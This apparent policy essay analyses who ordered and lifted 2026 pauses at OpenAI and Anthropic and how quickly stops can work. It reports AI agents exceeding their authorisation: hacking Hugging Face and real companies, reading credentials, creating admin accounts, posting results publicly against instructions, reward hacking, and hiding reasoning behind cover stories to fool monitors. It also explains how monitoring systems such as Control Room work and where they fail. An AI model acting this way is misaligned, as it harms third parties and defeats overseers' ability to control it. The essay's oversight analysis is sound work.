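OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed work on their models about a dozen times in 2026. The companies supplied most of the dates but rarely said who made the decisions. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the only case in which it is publicly clear who ordered the stop and who allowed the restart, and the US Department of Commerce did both.

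### Internal use of a long-running model

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods and let a limited number of employees use it. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not predicted, so the company cut off access. It restored access several weeks before it disclosed the incident on 20 July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*.

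One of those actions could not be undone. OpenAI staff had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model also submitted them to the contest's public page. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

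Before restoring access, OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by putting the model back into some of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be minor. This was a sensible test for a restart, but OpenAI did not disclose who set the test, who ordered the pause, when the pause began or how long it lasted.

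### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. They ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The detailed timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) starts well before the attack:

- **Around 26 May.** A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
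- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **4–5 July.** The agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline.
- **7 July.** OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. Agents were back on the public internet the next day.
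- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack, without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July.** Another alert pointed to unusual account activity inside OpenAI.
- **20 July.** OpenAI stopped the evaluations, connected them to the attack and told Hugging Face.
- **23 July.** Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models.
- **25 July.** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it.
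- **29 July.** OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family.

The advice of 27 June is the year's best-documented decision not to stop. The on-call staff knew which evaluation was causing the trouble and that its agents were using the message board, but they let it run. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the agents' communication was.

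OpenAI's stop on 20 July came a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face had ended it without OpenAI's help, two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But the stop did end activity still going on inside OpenAI. In the five hours after the 19 July alert, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and created an administrator account.

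OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection partly by luck. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with its own break-in.

OpenAI does not name who ordered the halts of 20 and 25 July. It refers to "responders" and says that the teams involved reported regularly to executive leadership. It plans to clarify "decision rights" over pausing activity and approving its return, which suggests that in July staff were unsure who held those rights. OpenAI gave the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee described earlier, oversight of the review that followed (OpenAI, 2026). The company is allowing models back one workload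 at a time, under new restrictions, and has not identified who approves each workload.

### The pauses of August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked each job separately.

OpenAI announced a larger halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It didn't say when the pause began, but if the two weeks had ended by the announcement, the start was no later than 4 August. It was presumably no earlier than 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its part in the attack.

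OpenAI has explained the pause in different ways. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. The attack probably added urgency to work that OpenAI already considered necessary.

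After testing its next flagship model, Astra, for a few days, OpenAI announced on Friday 7 August that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability and was pausing some internal work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI also voluntarily told the US administration that it planned to delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This stop followed a test result and was separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had taken no part.

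Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the August measures to reporters. OpenAI did not say whether either of them had ordered the pauses. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but outsiders do not know who decided that the run had met them. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

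### September's training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and the company stopped the run, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models more broadly.

Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, connects the pause to different events. The pause came after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the sites included those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, where the models read publicly available information.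 OpenAI may have been reacting to all of these events.

It is unclear whether the pause has ended. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI can judge. On 18 November it described in the present tense how it trains frontier models, which suggests some training was running again. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post of 30 November, thought OpenAI had lost about six weeks to safety problems in the autumn, but cited no source.

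OpenAI also learned late about an intrusion by its agents into a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The intrusion happened on 18 June and the company found out in August, so at least 44 days passed before anyone could have stopped work because of it. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July without knowing about the intrusion.

On 28 September, while training of its top models was paused, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its actions to users. Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models, and Jain described a trade-off in which a more persistent model may also be more inclined to do things nobody permitted.

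Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. No one has disclosed when they did so or how long management took to respond. Jain explained the decision and Altman defended it, but neither claimed to have made it. The Associated Press called the stop a delay, while CBS reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. OpenAI gave no new release date in either account.

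### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar. On 23 July it began reading records of past hacking evaluations, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified three break-ins, the earliest in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

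In the most serious case, Claude gained access to a company's database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything, so their own security teams would probably not have prompted a stop.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. The company found it in August, at least six months later, while gathering records for an investigation it had asked METR to conduct. METR had not yet begun that investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

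External hacking evaluations of unreleased models stayed paused for several weeks, while internal evaluations restarted sooner. Reuters reported that the external evaluations were running again by 31 August. Anthropic had asked outside testers to adopt new rules, such as blocking internet access by default and monitoring runs as they happen.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published that day, disclosed other stops. Anthropic had paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which a model trains. Most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic writes throughout that "we" paused and resumed the work, without naming anyone.

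The company had also intervened twice before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff found problems in over 10% of the environments and returned those to training only after repairing them.

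Anthropic was also holding Mythos back from general release at that time. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, so withholding a model from general release may not keep everyone out.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement that to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer (quoted in Willison, 2026).

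A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. The department ordered a partial stop, which Anthropic made complete to comply.

The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic complied, although it considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

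The order lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the stronger model at hacking. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept its restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*), and Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

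### A training run that has not started

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company would use the extra time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

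Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on the delay, but did not say who made the decision or when. Anthropic had already told investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, as Tech Trenches discovered. The decision was therefore at least 35 days old when Amodei published his essay about it.

He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it to help build more capable successors, according to Tech Trenches. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

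### The intervals compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means the company's account gives no date. A dash means the step does not apply or its date is not established. Some figures are ranges, calculated from the earliest and latest dates that fit the accounts above.

| Stop | Event to detection | Detection to decision | Decision to announcement | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three days of training discarded (February) | About 3 days | Undisclosed | 6–7 months | – |
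| Anthropic: changes to training environments frozen (April) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 4–5 months | About a month |
| OpenAI: internal use of the long-running model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | More than several weeks | Undisclosed |
| Commerce Department: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | – | Same day | 18 days |
| OpenAI: evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack | 8 days | About 1 day | 1 day | No end date given |
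| Anthropic: hacking evaluations | 12–16 weeks for the April case | Same day | 7 days | Up to 39 days for external ones |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | 12–16 weeks for the April case | Undisclosed | Up to 39 days | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning | 8 days | 1–16 days | 14–29 days | 2 weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| OpenAI: some work on Astra | – | A few days at most | A few days at most | Some work still paused on 18 August |
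| OpenAI: Medicare access (late detection) | 6–10 weeks | – | – | – |
| OpenAI: September training pause | Up to 5 days for all three steps | Included | Included | Not established |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | – | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No new release date |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | – | – | At least 35 days before the essay | At least 6 weeks planned |

### Were committees the slow part?

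The dated cases give little evidence that committees caused the delays. OpenAI did not notice the attack for eight days, but it stopped the evaluations about a day after the 19 July alert. Anthropic missed its April break-in for at least twelve weeks, but needed less than a day once it started looking. None of the accounts describes work continuing while a board or advisory group deliberated.

The result for OpenAI changes if detection means the first warning that someone could have acted on. OpenAI took 23 days to stop the evaluations for good if we count from the alert of 27 June, or about 55 days if we count from the observations of late May. On this reading, the company detected the danger early but decided late, though it was staff on duty who misjudged the danger, not a committee.

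Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. Its automated monitors flagged some as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Faster committees would not have helped in either case, because the people who saw the warnings saw no reason to escalate them.

This evidence has a serious gap because no decision dates have been published for the decisions most likely to need senior approval, such as the August training pause, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the pretraining delay. A committee could have spent days on any of them. The five days between OpenAI's first halt on 20 July and its complete stop of the model on 25 July may also include some deliberation, or only the search for copies. OpenAI found the last copy nine days after the first halt.

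### Stops without an incident

Companies sometimes stop without an incident. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of a test result, and Anthropic discarded three days of training after watching how a model behaved. Neither Anthropic's April freeze nor its pretraining delay followed an attack on anyone. The Commerce Department acted on a suspected weakness.

The broadest halts to work already under way came in July, August and September, and each followed an incident at the company itself or at a competitor. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, although its own models had been breaking into real systems since January. Neither Astra nor GPT-6.1 had carried out an attack when OpenAI paused the first and made its decision on the second, but both decisions came within weeks of serious incidents, when caution had more support inside and outside the company.

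Several of the preventive stops also required relatively little commercial sacrifice. A model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to discard the February training. The pretraining delay holds back a run that had not begun. Two OpenAI decisions are stronger counterexamples. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a flagship model, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned launch.

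The companies also choose which stops to publish. Anthropic disclosed its February and April measures months later, in a post about changes it made after its summer incidents. It may have made other preventive stops without disclosing them, or published every one that reflected well on it.

### Checking a pause from outside

Customers can verify that a company has withdrawn a model from sale because the model stops responding. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, everyone who used it knew within hours. Outsiders cannot observe a halt to training in this way, so they have to rely on the company for the date it began, what it covered and whether it happened at all.

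Anthropic's statements in August show how incomplete a company's account can be. On 19 August, a day after OpenAI announced its training pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented this as the same step OpenAI had taken. Unless Anthropic's pause lasted only a few weeks, it was probably in force when the company said it did not need one. Anthropic may have meant that it did not need a pause as broad as OpenAI's, but readers on 19 August could not have known that it had paused any training.

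A company's account of what happened can also change. In July Anthropic attributed its three incidents mostly to a badly configured test environment. After a longer investigation it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. Publishing quickly and making corrections later is better than waiting months for a complete account, but it means the first explanation of any stop is provisional.

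Outside reviewers can assess only what they are allowed to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the 27 June decision not to stop and the whole response from 19 July onwards. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, validate key findings. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader because it covers records from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

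Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told NPR that auditors a company lets in voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company" (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). She suggested that legal protections would make their position more secure.

The pretraining delay is the hardest stop to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Others answered that an employee would expose a fake pause, or that Anthropic would not give up so much trust for so small a gain. Both are plausible reasons to expect honesty, but neither confirms the delay. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to the company, gives better evidence. It believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk,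 though only Anthropic knows the original date.

The 14-day wait has the same weakness. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to check the wait or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. METR's staff inside Anthropic probably have enough access to do both. They could also see whether pretraining starts in January and what Anthropic has finished by then.

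## Whether a stop can come fast enough

OpenAI can now cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. But noticing the danger and deciding to stop can take up to an hour under OpenAI's rules for serious alerts, and months if everyone waits for a scheduled review. A company therefore needs ways to stop work that do not depend on a meeting. Most of the publicly documented methods are OpenAI's.

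### How much changes between reviews

If a capability doubles every D months, a gap of T months between two reviews lets it grow by a factor of

2^(T/D)

A common measure of capability is task length, the time a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes about half the time. Recent readings put its doubling time at roughly four months. With D = 4, the gaps in current and proposed rules work out as follows:

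| Gap | Where it applies | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before a new frontier model helps to build its successors | 1.08 times |
| 60–90 days | The wait that Dario Amodei wants in law | 1.4–1.7 times |
| 3 months | Shortest usual interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | Longest interval between Risk Reports | 2.8 times |

A Risk Report that was accurate in January could thus describe models that handle tasks barely a third as long as the company's newest models can handle in July. Outside reviews add to the lag, which for METR's review of the August report was nearly one doubling of task length. The two-week wait, by contrast, gives staff time to study a model while task length at the frontier grows by about 8%. Amodei has said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put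 ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These figures are sensitive to the doubling time. If it were three months, a six-month gap would allow fourfold growth, and if it were seven months, only 1.8 times. The formula also works in reverse. A company that wanted no more than 25% growth between reviews would need one about every 39 days:

T = 4 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 1.3 months

Specialists could hardly write, criticise and approve a full risk assessment that often. It is more practical to keep the full review and add quicker checks that are not tied only to the calendar. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical teams report to leadership at regular intervals, each time computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list.

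Task length is only a rough stand-in for risk. A model that can work alone for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, because the danger also depends on the information it can provide about, say, pathogens, on which systems it can reach, and on safeguards that may have improved in the same months. Risk can also rise suddenly. An agent that can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack may do little damage, but gaining the ability to carry out the tenth may let it do a great deal. The smooth curve also averages over many models, while a single company might finish three new models or none between two reviews.

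### What a day's delay means in an incident

During an incident, the relevant timescale is hours rather than months. Suppose 1,200 agents are doing something they should not. If staff stop them after one hour, the agents will have worked for a total of 1,200 hours. If staff take a day, the total is 28,800 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work for one person.

Fortune reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they order a stop, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. Over the whole period, the 1,200 agents would work about 1,212 agent-hours, only 12 of them during the shutdown. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but a faster alert would reduce the total much more.

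The hour also begins only when the software detects something. OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and in that time 1,200 agents would accumulate 230,400 agent-hours.

Agent-hours measure how long people left the agents running, not how much damage the agents did. Hundreds of agents may repeat the same failed attempt while one finds an administrator's password. The figures are useful for comparing a fast and a slow response to the same incident, but not for comparing different incidents.

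### Four ways to act without a meeting

| Way to act | What triggers it | Who can override it | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interrupt | A monitor detects suspicious activity | Whoever can restore the job's authorisation (not publicly identified) | OpenAI |
| Authority delegated to staff | An alert that staff cannot explain | Senior management | OpenAI |
| Condition agreed in advance | A test result or event crosses a set line | People who judge the result or can rewrite the rule | OpenAI and Meta |
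| Approval point | Work reaches a stage that needs a yes | The approver, or management | OpenAI, with narrower versions at Google, Meta and Anthropic |

A company can combine all four, and OpenAI does. They fail in different ways, so one may catch what another misses.

### Automatic interrupts

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that can end any research job in which a model produces output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central way to track such jobs and stop them quickly. Raj explains how it works:

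1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation or a reinforcement learning experiment, and Control Room gives it an ID.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has authorisation.
4. If a monitor has ended the job, Control Room denies the request and the model generates nothing more for it.

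A researcher can end a job the same way. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engines briefly store recent authorisations instead of checking each one afresh.

OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because researchers write many different kinds of job and change them often, while the engines share a small amount of central code. This is sensible because an agent that had tampered with its own experiment could not keep running by ignoring an instruction to stop. In reinforcement learning, the switch also stops the copies of the model that act, because they need the engine for every step.

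The monitor is an AI model. One runs during all of OpenAI's frontier training and can order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI says this monitoring caught the agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September. That is good evidence that the monitoring can work, although OpenAI can only report the incidents it has noticed.

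Some triggers require little judgement. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI automatically stops training work if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. The trigger does not depend on the model's intent, so a persuasive explanation from the model makes no difference.

Most suspicious activity is more ambiguous, and OpenAI checks it in stages. According to Help Net Security, classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators look at the model's actions, any written reasoning and the order of events. People then review likely breaches of critical security boundaries.

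An example with invented numbers shows why the stages are useful. A company runs 100,000 jobs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which produces about 110 alerts, fewer than 10 of them real. Staff who see that many false alarms will soon start to ignore the alerts. If an investigator then dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, about 14 alerts remain, of which 9 are real. Staff can take those seriously, but the two checks together miss about one dangerous job in ten.

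The example assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a model that can mislead one may well mislead the other. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources inside the companies who say that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI designs its training to make this concealment less likely. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity should help because they do not depend on what the model writes, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown how well they work against a model that is trying to evade them.

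Control Room has limits even when the monitor is right. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a program that an agent had already launched could continue. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has ended jobs or how many of those stops were mistakes. The switch works only on engines connected to it, so it could not stop stolen weights running on someone else's machines. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running inside the company without going through Control Room.

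If Control Room fails, whether by accident or because of an attack, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, which could halt much of OpenAI's research. Refusing requests is safer than letting them through unchecked, but if the system is unreliable it will become unpopular, and researchers may press for exceptions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system introduced in August adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives a company short of chips a constant reason to monitor less of its work.

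### Staff on duty

People can notice things that no one trained a monitor to find, and they can weigh an alert against what they know about the experiment. OpenAI's half-hour rule lets its teams pause a run on their own authority and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

Someone may still explain away the alert too quickly. A 30-minute limit would not have changed the June decision to let OpenAI's hacking evaluation run, because the on-call staff believed they understood what was happening. Regular practice with past incidents might have changed that decision.

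Staff may also expect to get into trouble if they halt an important run. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told WBOI that the leading companies are racing each other, and questioned whether the public could trust them to weigh risks properly with a competitor "breathing down their neck". Employees several levels below the chief executive feel that pressure too, and their managers decide on their promotions.

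A company could instead give the authority to one senior person, such as the head of safety, who could more easily resist a research director. No developer is publicly known to have given its head of safety the power to end a training run against the chief executive's wishes. The best arrangement would probably use both, letting duty staff halt a run at any hour and allowing only the chief executive or the board to overrule the head of safety.

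### Conditions agreed in advance

A company can also decide beforehand which results will stop the work. Under safety frameworks, if a model shows a sign of danger, then certain safeguards must be in place. Campos and colleagues propose making this rule measurable by pairing a threshold for the sign of danger, such as the model's score on hacking tasks, with a threshold for the safeguards, such as how often containment works.

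To choose the danger threshold, the company first describes how harm would happen. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise by 10 percentage points the chance that a criminal group gets malware into a large American company, then testing the model on those tasks. The company can do most of this work before training finishes, leaving only the measurements and an open-ended search for unexpected dangers. That way, it settles the difficult argument about what a result means before it has a valuable model waiting for release.

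OpenAI's duty to halt development at its Critical threshold is a condition of this kind. So is Meta's rule that a high score on simple hacking tests blocks a planned deployment until harder tests are complete. Meta's rule is easier to enforce because it uses a number. OpenAI's managers have to judge whether a model has reached Critical, and could be slow to decide that it has.

Even a precise condition can miss the danger. A company can't write a threshold for a problem it hasn't thought of, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test if it detects the test. The company can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did when it removed most of its commitment to pause. Requiring the board's agreement and a month's public notice for any change would keep managers from dropping a condition as soon as it became inconvenient.

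### Approval points

Approval points are the best protection against dangers that monitors miss, because work pauses at them even if nobody has detected a problem. OpenAI requires approval between a model's stages and before each research job that involves agents.

Both of those approvals come before the work begins. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that companies should require structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A long run would then need fresh approval to continue, which would close much of the gap left by a single check at the start. OpenAI is still writing the framework for this, and it calls full safety cases an aspiration because researchers cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

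Anthropic's 14-day wait is a weaker version because it ends automatically. If staff were still studying a worrying result on day 14, someone would have to decide to extend the wait.

The main danger with approval points is that approval becomes routine. A reviewer who sees hundreds of similar applications may stop reading them closely, especially if refusing one means an argument with a senior researcher. Staff can also describe a job so that it falls outside the rule. Anthropic exempts safety and security research from its wait, and much of that work also reveals how to make models more capable.

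### When one person should stop work alone

Suppose that an engineer on duty sees signs that agents in a training run may be breaking into another company, and the people who would normally decide cannot meet until tomorrow. The engineer can make two mistakes: waiting when the danger is real, or stopping the run when it is not. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the extra harm if the stop waits for the meeting, and C the cost of a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. The engineer should act alone if the expected harm of waiting is greater than the expected cost of a mistaken pause:

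p × H > (1 − p) × C

The numbers in this example are invented. The engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If it is, another day of activity would cause $200 million of harm. An idle cluster costs $4 million a day, and restarting takes two hours, so pausing until tomorrow would cost about $4.3 million.

- Expected harm of waiting: 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million
- Expected cost of a mistaken pause: 0.95 × $4.3 million ≈ $4.1 million

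The engineer should stop the run, even though the alarm is probably false. With these costs, stopping is better whenever the chance of real danger is above about 2% (4.3 ÷ 204.3).

Now suppose the group can meet within an hour. If the harm builds up evenly, an hour's delay would cause $8.3 million in harm, or an expected $0.42 million. The pause would now last three hours, including two to restart, and cost $0.5 million, or an expected $0.48 million. Asking first is therefore slightly better. But it would be a mistake if the agents were about to do something irreversible, because the harm would come all at once.

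The engineer on duty at night won't know these quantities accurately. The calculation is more useful to the people who write the rules, because it shows how small a chance of disaster can justify a short pause. It also shows a conflict of interest, since the company would bear all of the $4.3 million, while most of the $200 million would fall on the agents' victims. A company that considered only its own losses would wait too often, so it should settle the engineer's authority before an incident, when nobody is weighing the cost of pausing a particular run.

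A longer pause, such as two weeks, can shrink a company's lead as well as leave its hardware idle. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. One person's authority to stop work should therefore last only the hours or days until others can meet. The work should then stay paused until the group has decided whether to resume it.

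### Pauses started by technical staff

In her plan for a national AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse explains how any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. A company could adopt most of it.

A worried employee would ask one designated person for a pause, and that person would carry it out without anyone else's permission. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of acting. The employee would then have about an hour to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.

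She draws on industries that learned this lesson from accidents. After several fatal crashes in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to speak up, because investigators often found that someone had failed to pass on a warning. Practice can also help warnings reach senior leaders faster. After the US government set up a special channel for urgent intelligence in 1959, the time a critical message took to reach the White House fell within a year from nine and a half hours to less than one. Government staff still rehearse with test messages, which they try to deliver in under ten minutes.

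The obvious objection is that somebody might abuse the power, either to sabotage the project or because they oppose it altogether. Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem. If 1,000 employees each had a 0.1% chance of halting a run by mistake in a given month (again, invented numbers), the chance of at least one mistaken halt would be 63%:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage from a mistaken pause by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. She also considers a weaker arrangement, in which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. That would prevent most mistaken pauses, but it would be too slow if a model could do irreversible damage within minutes. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Since a one-hour pause causes little disruption, it is reasonable to let staff start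 one without settling that question first.

### Why restarting should need more consent

A company that stops a model by mistake loses time and money but can correct the error the next day, whereas a mistaken restart can put a dangerous model back into operation, and some of the damage may be permanent. Restarting is also rarely urgent, so there is usually time to ask more people.

Stopping and restarting also need different evidence. One alarming log entry can be enough to justify stopping, but to restart safely, staff need to know what went wrong, whether it happened anywhere else and whether the repair works. When OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations in July, agents were back on the internet within a day. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a quick fix can make matters worse by teaching a model to hide the behaviour that caused the alarm.

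Under her proposal, the board would decide whether to restart based on a safety case, unless staff had already settled the concern at a lower level. At planned checkpoints, such as before internal use or before a model got access to new systems, work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. A minority of directors could therefore keep a model off, though not indefinitely if the team produced better evidence.

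The companies' restarts in 2026 are harder to assess. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, this time with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider. That was a real change, but it is not publicly known who judged it sufficient. Anthropic is using the delay to its next pretraining run to move engineers from capabilities to safety and security. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens have already moved, more than 100 others are following, and smaller-scale research has continued. Amodei has not published a test that the company must pass before the run begins.

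Employees would hesitate to ask for a brief pause if restarting took weeks of paperwork. A company can avoid this by requiring more approval to restart after a longer or more serious pause. A duty manager could end a one-hour halt over a faulty sensor, while restarting a run that had broken into outside systems would need the board's approval. Reviewers should also have deadlines. If they miss one, the decision should go to someone more senior, and the run should stay off until it is made.

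### What employees can do now

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can report the concern, refuse to work on the model or go public. None of these directly stops a training run unless the employee also has delegated authority.

Most companies have an internal channel for reports, but they are only obliged to receive the reports. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers channels that must end in a decision. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three people considers an employee's technical objection. Ideally, they are experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. An AI company could set up a similar panel within weeks, but it would need a rule about whether work stops during the hearing.

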